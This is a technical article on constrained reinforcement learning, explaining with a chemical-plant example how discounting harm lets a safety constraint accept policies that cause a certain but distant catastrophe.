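# Discounted safety constraints in reinforcement learning and the undervaluing of distant catastrophe

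## Constrained Markov decision processes and how they limit harm

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Engineers who also want the system to be safe often add another signal that measures harm, and require the learned behaviour to keep that harm under a limit. This approach is called constrained reinforcement learning, and its standard mathematical model is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP).

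Most users of constrained Markov decision processes give reward less weight the later it arrives, and they usually discount harm at the same rate. This changes little for small harms that occur steadily, such as scrapes and minor spills, but a catastrophe may occur only once, and late. With a common discount factor of 0.99 per step, a disaster 1,000 steps ahead has about 0.00004 times the weight of an immediate one. A limit on discounted harm can therefore allow behaviour that is certain to end in catastrophe, provided the catastrophe is far enough in the future.

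### A plant that can explode

Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, use the example of a chemical plant that may explode if its temperature or pressure exceeds a threshold. Suppose a software controller sets the plant's valves and heaters once a minute, so that each minute is a step. The readings of temperature, pressure and tank level make up the state, the valve and heater settings are the action, and the minute's yield is the reward. A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of these states, actions and rewards, together with the probabilities of the starting states and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that nothing earlier matters once the current state is known. A policy, written π, is the controller's rule for choosing an action in each state. The rule may be to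 choose at random, with fixed probabilities.

Anyone who writes a safety limit has to check that the state includes everything the danger depends on. In their main experiment, Geibel and Wysotzki controlled a feed tank with random inflows, upstream of a distillation column. If the state contains only the time, the controller cannot detect that the tank is likely to overflow after the outlet has been shut for a long time. Adding the controller's past actions to the state makes this risk detectable and restores the Markov property.

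The model represents an explosion, which ends production for good, as an absorbing state, one that the plant never leaves. Geibel and Wysotzki object to discouraging the controller from entering this state by subtracting a large penalty from the reward, because that leaves the probability of an explosion unknown and because it seems wrong to fold the loss of human lives into a figure for yield. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei add that no formula turns a desired level of safety into the right penalty before training starts. If the penalty is too small, the system learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the system may learn nothing.

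A CMDP keeps the two apart. Besides the reward it has a cost signal, c, the number charged at each step for harm. For the plant, c is 1 at the step when the explosion happens and 0 at every other step. The problem is then to

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d,

where J_r(π) is the reward that policy π earns in expectation, J_c(π) is some total or average of its expected cost, and d is the threshold, the largest value that the designer allows. A model can have several cost signals, each with its own threshold.

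J_c is an expectation, so a policy can satisfy the constraint and still do great harm in a particular run. Many papers also average over the starting states, so many harmless starts can offset a dangerous one. Geibel and Wysotzki, and *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, instead require the limit to hold from each starting state.

A designer can misspecify the cost as easily as the reward, even when the two are kept separate. Ray and colleagues address the criticism that constraints therefore only move the difficulty around. They answer that people can teach a system its cost function by the same methods as its reward function, and that a rule such as not striking a human carries over from one task to the next, while a reward for assembling widgets would not. This is a fair argument for using constraints, but it does not address how to add up the cost.

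### Three ways to add up cost

Most papers use one of three measures. In the table, E is the expectation, cₜ is the cost at step t, and γ is the discount factor, a number below 1.

| Measure | Formula | What it adds up |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted cost | E[ Σ γᵗ cₜ ], t = 0, 1, 2, … | All future costs, each shrunk by a further factor γ for every step of delay |
| Average cost | lim E[ Σ cₜ ] / T as T → ∞, t from 0 to T − 1 | The cost per step in the limit of endless operation |
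| Total cost | E[ Σ cₜ ], t from 0 to H − 1, or without end | Every cost at full weight, over a horizon of H steps (an episode or a lifetime) or for ever |

The same limit d means different things under the three measures. If a plant leaks at one step in twenty on average and each leak has a cost of 1, its average cost is 0.05 per step, its discounted cost at γ = 0.99 is 0.05/(1 − 0.99) = 5, and its total cost over 1,000 steps is 50. Lim and Yoo (2026), in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism*, warn that the limit must be on the same scale as the measure. They note that if no single cost exceeds c_max, the discounted cost cannot exceed c_max/(1 − γ), while an undiscounted total over H steps can reach H times c_max.

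### When the total cost is a probability

For an irreversible catastrophe the total cost has a very direct meaning. The plant can explode only once. Along any single run, then, the undiscounted costs add up to 1 if it ever explodes and to 0 if it never does. The expectation of a quantity that takes only the values 1 and 0 is the probability of the 1, so

total cost = probability that the catastrophe ever happens.

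Geibel and Wysotzki prove this with one technical precaution: a failed plant moves to an extra, empty absorbing state, and the cost is charged on that last move, so that the sum is 1 even for a run that begins in failure. A threshold of d = 0.001 on the total cost therefore allows at most a one in a thousand chance of an explosion. Over a finite horizon of H steps, the threshold limits the probability of an explosion within those steps. If the plant's hazard, the probability that it explodes at a given step if it has not exploded before, is 0.0001 at every step, its total cost over 10,000 steps is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.63.

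The expected total equals the probability of entering an unsafe state only if the system is charged once. Some designers instead charge 1 for every step the system spends in an unsafe state, so the total counts unsafe steps. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) note in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the probability of at least one unsafe step is never more than the expected number of them. A limit on the expected count is therefore a cautious limit on the probability.

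Discounting can understate risk. Geibel and Wysotzki define a "discounted risk", which weights a one-time cost for entering an unsafe state at step t by γᵗ, and point out that it is never larger than the true risk. A policy can therefore keep its discounted risk within a limit while its true risk exceeds that limit. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), on humanoid and flying robots, bounds the error for a related cost function. With γ = 1, keeping the cumulative cost within its limit guarantees that the probability of ever being unsafe stays below the chosen level δ. With γ below 1, the probability can exceed δ by an amount on the order of δ · T · (1 − γ), where T is the length of the task. This bound vanishes as γ approaches 1, but for a fixed γ it grows with T.

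### The price on cost and the forecast of cost

Algorithms for CMDPs rely on two devices. A Lagrange multiplier, λ, is a price on cost. The algorithm looks for the solution of

min over λ ≥ 0, max over π, of J_r(π) − λ (J_c(π) − d),

and it does so by alternating small steps. It improves the policy at the current price, then corrects the price. If the plant's policy has a measured cost of 0.004 and the threshold is 0.001, the constraint is violated and λ goes up; once the cost falls below 0.001, λ comes down again. At λ = 5,000 an explosion weighs as much as 5,000 units of yield. This resembles the penalty that a designer might have set by hand, except that training finds its size from the threshold.

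Geibel and Wysotzki ran a small experiment on the same principle, but put an adjustable weight on the reward where others put one on the cost. Their world is a six-by-six grid with fatal squares along two edges. One goal lies close to those edges and the other in the far corner, and a move goes astray with probability 0.21. They allowed a risk of at most 0.13 from any starting square. The policy with the lowest risk earned an average reward of 0.442. A policy trained on reward alone earned 0.46 but exceeded the risk limit when starting from two of the squares. They gradually raised the weight on reward from zero and found a policy between the two that kept within the limit from every square. Meeting the limit reduced the reward only slightly here, though such a small grid is a mild test.

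The other device is a cost critic, a learned function that predicts future cost from the current state. It is useful because harm may follow long after the action that caused it. If the predicted cost jumps when the controller shuts a valve, the algorithm can penalize that action without waiting for an explosion. A critic also helps when runs are short. Lim and Yoo train on many simulated environments in parallel, and most updates take place before any episode has ended, when the current policy's total cost over an episode is not yet available. They estimate it either by combining segments from different phases of the episode or by using the critic. Their critic, like most, predicts discounted cost, so its correct output for a distant explosion is close to zero, even when the explosion is certain.

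### Why discounting is the default

The first reason for discounting is that an infinite sum may have no finite value. If two plants leak forever at steady rates, both have an infinite total cost, even if one leaks much more slowly, so their totals cannot be compared. With γ below 1, the sum stays finite. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) gives this reason and adds that discounting is optional for a task that ends. Discounting is also unnecessary for a catastrophe whose cost is counted only once, since the total cannot exceed 1.

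Convergence is the weightier motive. A critic learns by the Bellman update, which replaces the estimate for a state by the cost of the current step plus γ times the expected estimate for the next state:

new V(s) = c + γ · E[ V(next state) ].

Applying the update to two different sets of estimates adds the same cost c to both, so c cancels when the results are subtracted. The remaining difference is γ times an average of the old differences. An average cannot exceed the largest value in it, so the largest gap after the update is at most γ times the largest gap before it. This makes the update a contraction, meaning a map that brings any two points closer by at least a fixed factor. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) states that there is therefore exactly one set of estimates that the update leaves unchanged, and that repeated updates converge to it from any starting point.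 The error halves within about 7 updates at γ = 0.9 and about 69 at γ = 0.99.

When γ = 1, the update is no longer guaranteed to converge to the correct cost estimate. For example, if a plant can idle forever in a safe state at no cost, the update for that state is V = 0 + V. Any number satisfies this, so a false estimate of 0.3 would stay at 0.3. With γ = 0.99, the update is V = 0.99V, which only V = 0 satisfies. The same problem arises for measures other than summed cost. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from control theory that tracks the smallest safety margin a system will ever have. The method's undiscounted update is not a contraction, so researchers added a discount factor to make learning possible, without arguing that late failures matter less.

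Discounting also makes guarantees easier to state. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) proves an upper bound on how far one update of its algorithm can push the cost above d. The bound contains the factor γ/(1 − γ)², which is 90 at γ = 0.9 and 9,900 at γ = 0.99. As γ approaches 1, the bound grows without limit and the guarantee becomes meaningless.

Many papers use the same discount factor γ for cost and reward without comment. Sun, Kim and How (2020), in *FISAR*, acknowledge that the two factors could differ but use one "for notational simplicity". Equal factors also make the problem easier to solve, because reward minus λ times cost is then an ordinary discounted reward, which any standard algorithm can maximise for a given λ. Wachi and colleagues give this as a reason the formulation is popular. Equal factors also keep the best policy simple. Geibel and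 Wysotzki cite results by Feinberg and Shwartz showing that, for a fixed start, one constraint and equal factors, some optimal policy never changes over time and needs to choose at random in at most one state. With unequal factors, the optimal policies that Feinberg and Shwartz found may have to change during an initial period. For this kind of reason, Geibel and Wysotzki suggest discounting the risk to cure oscillation in training, though in their grid experiment the algorithm settled down without it.

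There are other arguments for discounting, such as the chance that operation ends early, but researchers built it into the algorithms to keep sums finite and ensure convergence. Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026), writing from a robot-planning perspective in *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning*, object that a discount factor chosen to keep sums finite has little engineering meaning. They note that planners usually get finite sums by letting the task end when it reaches its goal, which leaves the true costs unchanged.

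### From queues to catastrophes

The CMDP began outside safety research. Eitan Altman, who collected the theory in the 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, had traffic in mind, and Routledge's description of the book mentions a single controller that must limit delays and losses while increasing throughput. The book covers discounted, average and total cost in separate chapters. A year earlier, *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* (Altman, 1998) had developed the Lagrangian approach for total cost, with discounted cost as a special case. The two are related because if a process has a chance of 1 − γ at each step of stopping for good at no further cost, its total cost equals the discounted cost of the same process without the stopping. The theory therefore included undiscounted constraints from the start.

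In 2005, Geibel and Wysotzki used the framework to constrain the probability of failure. Methods for large problems were still lacking, however. Linear programming can solve a CMDP with finitely many states and known probabilities, but it does not work for a robot with continuous joints and a neural network policy. In 2017, Achiam and colleagues presented Constrained Policy Optimization as the first general-purpose algorithm for such systems to guarantee near-satisfaction of the constraint at every update. They tested it on simulated walking robots and measured cost as a discounted sum, using the same γ as for the reward.

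In 2019 Ray and colleagues, then at OpenAI, proposed making constrained reinforcement learning the main formalism for safe exploration, which means learning without doing harm along the way. They called the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) the de facto standard and published Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks for comparing algorithms. On its 18 constrained tasks, the simple Lagrangian methods kept costs far closer to the limit than Constrained Policy Optimization did, but earned much less reward. These tests used the undiscounted sum of costs over an episode.

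Papers on new algorithms have mostly kept the discounted definition. *CSPO* (2026) counts a policy as safe if its discounted cost is at most d, and *SGPC* (2026) uses the same γ for reward and cost. *CRAX* describes its constraint as a limit on expected discounted cost, and Rao and colleagues define the CMDP in the same way. Lim and Yoo also start from the discounted definition, but they observe that many tasks in the field set the threshold on the undiscounted sum of costs over an episode. An engineer who takes d from such a task and the formula from such a paper gets a limit that was not intended in either source.

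## Working out what a discounted constraint permits

Let T be the step at which the catastrophe happens, with T infinite on a run where it never happens. T is random, since the same policy can fail early on one run and late on another. The cost signal is 1 at step T and 0 at every other step, so the discounted sum along a run has a single term, γᵀ, which counts as 0 if T is infinite. Averaging over runs gives

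discounted cost = E[γᵀ] = Σ γᵗ · P(T = t), t = 0, 1, 2, …

Without the factors γᵗ, the sum would be the probability that the catastrophe ever happens. The discounted cost falls when the catastrophe becomes less likely or merely comes later. At γ = 0.99, delaying the catastrophe by 69 steps lowers the discounted cost as much as halving its probability, and delaying it by 229 steps lowers the cost as much as dividing its probability by ten.

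### Three policies under one limit

In this example, γ = 0.99, d = 0.001, and three policies are available for the chemical plant, with one decision a minute.

- Policy A has a risky start-up. It fails at step 10 with probability 0.002, and otherwise never.
- Policy B runs a vessel slightly too hot, so that the wall thins a little every minute. The vessel bursts for certain at step 1,000.
- Policy C has the same small hazard, 0.00001, at every step.

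For A, the sum has one term, 0.002 × 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.0018. For B, it is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.000043. C takes a little more work. To fail at step t, the plant must first survive t steps, so with hazard h the probability of failing at step t is h(1 − h)ᵗ. The discounted cost is then a geometric series:

Σ γᵗ h (1 − h)ᵗ = h / (1 − γ(1 − h)) = 0.00001 / 0.0100099 ≈ 0.000999.

| Policy | Discounted cost | Within d = 0.001? | Probability of failure within 100,000 steps |
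|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0018 | No | 0.002 |
| B | 0.000043 | Yes | 1 |
| C | 0.000999 | Yes | 0.63 |

The constraint rejects A and accepts B and C. Over 100,000 steps, which is about 69 days of operation, A is by far the safest and B is certain to destroy the plant. The discounted cost ranks the three in the opposite order.

The error also affects training, because the algorithm uses the same figures to decide which behaviour to discourage. With a penalty weight of λ = 5,000, it deducts about 9 units of yield for A's small early risk but only about 0.2 units for B's certain explosion. If B yields even slightly more than C, the algorithm favours B, and the plant explodes 16 hours and 40 minutes after it starts. The ACPO paper, which presents an algorithm that limits average cost, also criticises discounted costs for favouring short-term safety.

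B is a simple case of a common kind of harm. Wear, corrosion, a slowly filling tank and a shrinking reserve all leave a system safe for a long time and then make it fail quickly. Because the failure comes late, a discounted constraint counts little of it against the policy that caused it.

Designers sometimes want a preference for delay. From some states no policy can avoid a violation, and postponing it is at least an improvement. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the discounted sum of costs for such states, where the system should do the least discounted damage and return to safety if it can. The preference for delay becomes a problem when the choice is between a policy that delays a certain catastrophe and one that would probably avoid it.

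### The step from which a certain catastrophe passes

A policy that is certain to fail at step t has discounted cost γᵗ, so it meets the constraint if γᵗ ≤ d. Taking logarithms and dividing by ln γ, which is negative and therefore reverses the inequality, gives

t ≥ ln d / ln γ.

From this step on, the constraint permits a catastrophe that is certain to happen. In the running example the formula gives 687.3, so the first such step is 688, and B is well past it. The table shows the first permitted step for other choices.

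| Threshold d | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 | γ = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 688 | 6,905 | 69,075 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1,375 | 13,809 | 138,149 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 2,062 | 20,713 | 207,223 |

The discount factor has much more influence than the threshold d on the earliest step at which the constraint permits a catastrophe that is certain to happen. At γ = 0.99, making d ten times stricter delays that point by only 229 steps, however strict d was before. For γ close to 1, ln γ is close to −(1 − γ), so the earliest permitted step is roughly ln(1/d) / (1 − γ), and bringing γ ten times closer to 1 makes it about ten times later. A designer who kept γ = 0.99 and wanted to rule out such a catastrophe at every step up to 100,000 would need a threshold below 10⁻⁴³⁶.

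A catastrophe that is less than certain can satisfy the constraint at an earlier step than a certain one. If it happens at step t with probability p, and otherwise never, the condition becomes p · γᵗ ≤ d. In the running example, the constraint permits a probability of up to 0.001 at step 0, about 0.01 at step 229, about 0.1 at step 458, and 1 from step 688.

Anyone judging a limit should convert steps to clock time, because the number of steps alone doesn't show how safe the limit is. For the plant, 1,375 steps last almost 23 hours, so a limit that looks like one in a million permits an explosion that is certain to happen the next day. For a robot that makes 50 decisions a second, 1,375 steps last 27.5 seconds. Even with γ = 0.999, the robot's limit permits a certain catastrophe after about four and a half minutes.

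Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated quadrotor at this rate, 50 decisions a second, with γ = 0.99. Their manoeuvre, a vertical loop below a ceiling, takes only 106 steps, or about 2.1 seconds, so a violation at the last step would still keep about 35% of its weight. In a ten-minute flight with the same settings, a violation at almost any point would have almost no weight. A good result on short episodes is therefore weak evidence about long operation, even if nothing else changes.

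Changing the control rate also changes the safety limit. If an engineer doubles the number of decisions per second and leaves γ and d alone, the earliest time at which the constraint permits a catastrophe is halved. To keep that time unchanged, the engineer has to replace γ with its square root, which is about 0.995 if γ was 0.99.

For a steady hazard the threshold works much better. Solving the formula for policy C gives the largest constant hazard that the constraint accepts:

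h = d(1 − γ) / (1 − γd), or roughly d(1 − γ) for small d.

With γ = 0.99 and d = 0.001, this is just above 0.00001, so C passes narrowly. The mean time to failure at that hazard is about 100,000 steps, or 33 minutes for the robot with 50 steps a second. Lowering d to 10⁻⁶ reduces the permitted hazard a thousandfold and raises the mean time to failure to about 23 days. The same change moves the earliest permitted time of a catastrophe that is certain to happen from 13.8 to 27.5 seconds. A strict discounted limit can therefore give some protection against a risk that is the same at every step, but it gives almost none against a risk that builds up. An engineer has to know which kind of risk the system has in order to interpret d.

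### Discounted cost as the chance of failure before a random stop

The discounted cost is an exact probability, though not the one that most readers of a safety limit would expect. Imagine that after each step a biased coin decides whether the run ends, with probability 1 − γ of ending. Let N be the last step before the end, so that N = n with probability (1 − γ)γⁿ. The run gets as far as step t only if the coin lets it continue t times, which has probability γᵗ. The coin has nothing to do with the plant, so the probability that the catastrophe happens at step t and the run gets that far is P(T = t) · γᵗ. Adding over all t gives

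P(T ≤ N) = Σ P(T = t) · γᵗ = E[γᵀ].

The discounted cost is therefore the probability that the catastrophe happens by a random stopping time. *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* (2009) uses such a random time to explain how a discount factor changes the problem of reaching a goal before a disaster. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021) likewise interprets the discount factor as the probability that an episode continues.

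With γ = 0.99, half of these imaginary runs end within 69 steps, and only about one in 23,000 reaches step 1,000. B's cost is low only because the imaginary plant almost always shuts down before the vessel bursts. In C, the coin has a 0.01 chance of ending the run at each step, while the hazard is 0.00001, so the coin ends the run first about 999 times in 1,000. Only A fails early enough for the stop to make little difference. A designer who writes γ = 0.99 into a safety limit has assumed that the real system stops in this way, which may or may not be true.

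Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, reach the same result from the other side. They start from a chance constraint, meaning a limit on the probability of an unsafe event, and show that it is equivalent to a limit on discounted cost. Their algorithm, SAILR, learns with the help of a backup policy that takes over whenever the learner proposes too risky an action. As with the plant, the unsafe region is absorbing and only entering it costs 1. The constraint is

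(1 − γ) Σ γʰ · P(the first h steps are safe) ≥ 1 − δ, h = 0, 1, 2, …,

where δ is the failure probability that the designer tolerates. The left-hand side is a weighted average of the chances of surviving for different lengths of time. The weights add up to 1 and shrink by a factor γ for each extra step.

To see why this limits the discounted cost, fix one run and suppose that its catastrophe comes at step T. Every stretch of the run that includes step T is unsafe, and every shorter stretch is safe. The weights of the unsafe stretches add up to

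(1 − γ)(γᵀ + γᵀ⁺¹ + γᵀ⁺² + …) = γᵀ,

and averaging over runs gives E[γᵀ]. The weighted chance of being unsafe is thus the discounted cost, and the constraint holds exactly when that cost is at most δ.

The result can be off by one factor of γ, depending on where a stretch ends. In the main text, Wagener and colleagues end stretch h at step h − 1, but in the appendix proof they count the cost through step h, as the equality requires. Under the main text's definition, the shortest unsafe stretch has length T + 1, and the weights add up to γᵀ⁺¹. The difference is 1% at γ = 0.99 and 10% at γ = 0.9, which can decide whether a policy close to the limit meets it. For example, a policy like C with a hazard of 0.0000101 has a cost of 0.001009 under the appendix's definition, which breaks the limit of 0.001, but 0.000999 under the main text's, which meets it.

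The choice of which step incurs the cost causes a similar shift. In the experiments of Yun and colleagues, the constrained baselines incur it at the step whose action takes the system out of the safe set. *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) assigns it to the unsafe state itself, one step later. The same crash therefore has a slightly higher discounted cost under the first rule. Anyone who carries a threshold from one paper to another should check which rule each paper uses, although the difference moves the earliest permitted crash by only one step.

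Li, Tang and Azizan (2026), in *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, restate the result for systems that must adapt to a new task while staying safe. Their safety value is the probability of never entering an unsafe state, given what the system has learned about the task. For training, they define a discounted version and prove that it equals the probability that no violation occurs up to and including a random stop. The discounted cost is one minus this discounted safety value, with no extra factor of γ.

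They also prove that for any fixed policy the discounted value approaches the true one as γ approaches 1. How close γ must be depends on the policy, because the steps before the policy's risk appears must carry hardly any weight. But a designer has to fix γ before the algorithm searches among all policies. Raising γ to 0.999 gives B a discounted cost of 0.37, far above the limit of 0.001, but a policy that is certain to fail at step 6,905 still passes. For every γ below 1 and every d above 0, the constraint accepts some policy that is certain to fail, provided the system allows a policy that delays failure long enough.

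The word "probability" can mislead readers. Wagener and colleagues describe the constraint as keeping the cumulative cost below the allowed failure probability, which is accurate only if the run's length is understood to be random. Their guarantee, that the learned policy's discounted cost exceeds the backup policy's by at most ε, has the same limitation. Here ε measures how far training fell short of the best solution. With a perfectly safe backup policy and ε = 0.001, the guarantee does not rule out a policy like B.

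Cost critics need the same care. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a tutorial, describes the safety critic, a cost critic for systems with random behaviour, as an estimate of the probability of a future violation. A discounted critic estimates the probability of a violation before the random stop, so an output of 0.001 is compatible with any true probability of a future violation from 0.001 to 1.

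In *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026) build an algorithm around survival up to a random stop. They note that their constraint averages survival over that random horizon and does not guarantee safety at each point in time. For example, B's chance of having survived is 1 at every step before 1,000 and 0 at every step after, yet the weighted average is 0.99996.

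Milosevic and colleagues also cover costs that the system can incur more than once, such as one for every step above a speed limit. The discounted cost is then the expected undiscounted cost built up by the random stop. This amount can exceed 1, but the imaginary early end affects it in the same way.

### The exception at a threshold of zero

If d is exactly 0, the discounted and undiscounted constraints admit the same policies. Every term γᵗ · P(T = t) is at least 0, so the sum is 0 only if every term is 0. Since γᵗ is positive for every finite t, each P(T = t) must then be 0. The discounted cost is therefore 0 exactly when the probability of catastrophe is 0. B fails because its discounted cost is 0.000043.

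Some research on strict safety depends on this fact. Yang and colleagues study systems without randomness, in which a policy started from a given state either violates a constraint at some definite step or never does. They want to find the feasible region, the set of states from which the policy stays safe forever. Testing this directly would mean checking infinitely many steps. They show that a discounted cost function can represent the region, because its value is 0 inside the region and positive outside it.

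One of their two examples is the constraint decay function, γᴺ, where N is now the number of steps until the first violation. It is E[γᵀ] with the randomness removed. It equals 1 at a violation, falls towards 0 as the violation gets further away, and reaches 0 only if no violation ever occurs. Outside the feasible region, its value shows how many steps remain before the violation. With γ = 0.99, for example, a value of 0.5 means that about 69 steps remain. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) uses the same function for a system whose behaviour is only partly known. There N is the smallest number of steps to a violation under the worst transitions the model allows, so a value of 0 means that no transitions the model allows lead to a violation.

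Yun and colleagues prove the corresponding result for a desirable event. In their method, a backup policy must bring the robot back to a small region known to be safe. The discounted value of reaching this region is positive exactly when the robot reaches it, for any discount factor between 0 and 1. Discounting only adds a preference for getting there sooner, which is useful here because getting back quickly lets the robot operate safely in a larger part of its state space.

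A threshold of zero is useful in few cases. It is sensible if the system is nearly deterministic or the designer can bound the worst case. But if every way of running the plant carries some hazard, however small, no policy meets that threshold, and the designer has to choose a positive d, which again permits a catastrophe that is far enough in the future.

Estimation error further limits how far ahead a discounted constraint can account for a catastrophe, because the algorithm compares the threshold with a critic's output, which is never exact. If the critic's error can be as large as 0.001 and γ = 0.99, a certain catastrophe more than about 687 steps ahead has a true cost below 0.001, so the critic may output 0 for it and still be within its error. A critic ten times as accurate can detect a catastrophe only 229 steps further ahead. Beyond about 8,700 steps, the true cost is below the smallest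 number that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic stores at full precision.

The critic can also overestimate the cost. If it outputs 0.0004 for a perfectly safe state, a limit of exactly zero rules that state out. Many neural critics cannot output 0. Yang and colleagues, and Li and colleagues, pass the output through a sigmoid, whose values lie strictly between 0 and 1, so both teams replace the zero limit with a small positive one. Li and colleagues require a discounted safety value of at least 1 − δ, with a positive δ "for numerical stability". This is a discounted cost limit with a positive threshold, so everything said above about such limits applies to it.

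Yang and colleagues treat a state as feasible if the network's output is below 0.1, which at γ = 0.99 corresponds to a violation more than 229 steps away. They justify the approximation for systems in which avoiding a violation for some finite number of steps is enough to avoid it forever. This is true of many mechanical systems. For example, a car that has room to brake now can usually keep that room. They tested the method on car following, lane keeping, a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor. It produced no violations from any feasible starting state on a grid, while each of the four competing algorithms violated a constraint on at least one task.

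The overheated vessel does not satisfy their condition. At the start, B's value is 0.000043, so a controller with a cut-off of 0.1 would count the state as safe. The value passes 0.1 only at about step 771, with 229 steps left. The controller would then try to prevent the burst, which is useful only if the wall is not already too thin to save. A positive cut-off is safe only if the system can still undo the harm when the critic first detects it, and a designer has to establish this from knowledge of the plant.

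Setting a constraint's limit to zero also does not ensure that training achieves it. Yun and colleagues tested two standard methods, Constrained Policy Optimization and a Lagrangian method, with a cost of 1 for each unsafe step and a limit of zero. The tasks were deliberately difficult. In lane keeping, the path that earned the most reward swung 2.5 metres from the centre of a lane that ended at 1.8 metres. Over ten training runs with 1,000 test episodes each, the Lagrangian method kept 30% of the lane-keeping episodes and 59% of the quadrotor episodes free of violations. Constrained Policy Optimization kept 64% and 70% free of violations. Distance in time cannot be the main explanation for these failures, because the episodes lasted at most 400 steps and even a violation at the last step kept nearly 2% of its weight.

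## Testing the reasons for discounting a catastrophe

Giving late harm a low weight is an error only if nothing in the situation justifies it. In *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, Dewanto and Gallagher (2021) distinguish two kinds of discount factor. Some describe a fact about the environment, such as an interest rate or the chance that someone shuts a robot down. Others, which they call artificial, belong only to the solution method. They write about reward, and a reason for discounting reward may not justify discounting irreversible harm.

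### Mathematical convenience

Discounting keeps infinite sums finite and makes a critic's updates converge. It may also do no harm, because a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions has a critical discount factor above which the best policies stay the same as the factor approaches 1. The mathematician David Blackwell introduced this idea in 1962. In the chemical plant example, policy A has a 0.002 chance of exploding at step 10, and policy B is certain to explode at step 1,000. Once γ exceeds about 0.9937, B has the higher discounted cost, as it should.

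This defence is incomplete because the critical factor depends on the environment, which the algorithm is still learning. Blackwell's result is also about ranking policies, whereas a safety limit checks whether a policy's discounted cost is below a threshold. At γ = 0.995, an explosion that is certain to happen at step 1,400 has a discounted cost of 0.0009, and a one in two thousand chance of an immediate explosion has a cost of 0.0005. The certain explosion is correctly ranked as worse, but both policies meet a limit of 0.001.

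Convenience also gives engineers a poor reason to lower γ. In an experiment that Dewanto and Gallagher present, a higher γ slowed learning, while a lower one led to worse policies. An engineer who lowers γ to save training time also loosens the safety limit, even though the harm is the same.

Georgiev and colleagues call discounting "a kind of mathematical hack". They accept that it might suit very unpredictable settings such as financial markets, but consider it dangerous in robotics because it departs so far from the true cost. In their example, a robot moves along six positions numbered 0 to 5, and the goal is at 5. A step taken from position x costs x + 1, so walking from 0 to the goal costs 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15. A robot that keeps pushing against the wall at 0 incurs a cost of 1 per step forever, so its total cost is infinite. With a discount factor of 0.9, however, staying at the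 wall costs 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 and walking to the goal costs about 11.4, so the optimal discounted plan never reaches the goal.

In this six-position example, the error disappears once the discount factor exceeds about 0.916, and Georgiev and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the factor carefully can avoid the problem. They also prove that wherever one policy reaches the goal and another can loop, some combination of step costs and discount factor makes the loop look better. Convenience justifies using discounting to compute a policy, provided that someone then checks the policy's undiscounted cost, but it is no reason to think that a late explosion does less damage.

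### The system may stop first

The discounted cost is the probability of a catastrophe before a random stop, so it is the right measure for a system that actually stops at that rate. If the plant closes for good with probability 0.01 each minute, for reasons unrelated to the controller's behavior, γ = 0.99 is correct, and an undiscounted total that ignores the closures would be too high. This is the best argument for discounting a catastrophe, and an engineer can check the facts it depends on.

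The stopping rate has to be based on evidence. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) shows that using a single γ amounts to believing that the rate is constant and exactly known. For the chemical plant, γ = 0.99 implies an average life of about 100 minutes, which is unrealistically short. If the plant runs for 100,000 minutes (69 days) on average before closing, the matching factor is 0.99999. B's discounted cost is then 0.99, which exceeds the limit.

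Uncertainty about the rate also matters, because the correct weight is the average of the weights for all the plausible rates. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) works this out for a rate λ with a gamma distribution, a flexible family of distributions over positive numbers. With shape α and rate parameter β, the chance of still running at time t is

S(t) = (β / (β + t))^α.

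With α = 1 and β = 100, the average stopping rate is 0.01 per step. The weight at step 1,000 is 100/1,100, or about 0.09, while a known rate of 0.01 gives about 0.00005. The weights differ because the average at late times comes mostly from the slow rates, under which the plant is still running. If d = 0.001, a certain catastrophe would satisfy the limit only at step 99,900 or later, compared with step 688 or later at γ = 0.99. An engineer who knows only the average stopping rate should therefore give late harm far more weight than the usual formula does.

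The stopping time must also be independent of the policy. Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues need this assumption in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) to show that a discounted sum is equivalent to a sum up to a random stopping time. Dewanto and Gallagher warn that a constant γ may be inaccurate if termination depends on states or actions.

Human operators rarely stop a machine at random. *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (2022) studies systems that an outside party, possibly a human, may shut down, with a probability that depends on the cost accumulated so far. The discount factor therefore varies with the system's behaviour, and the state has to include the accumulated cost. Policy B's vessel runs normally for 999 steps, so an operator who reacts to visible trouble has no reason to intervene. A constant γ implies that the operator is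 as likely to stop B as to stop a plant that leaks every hour.

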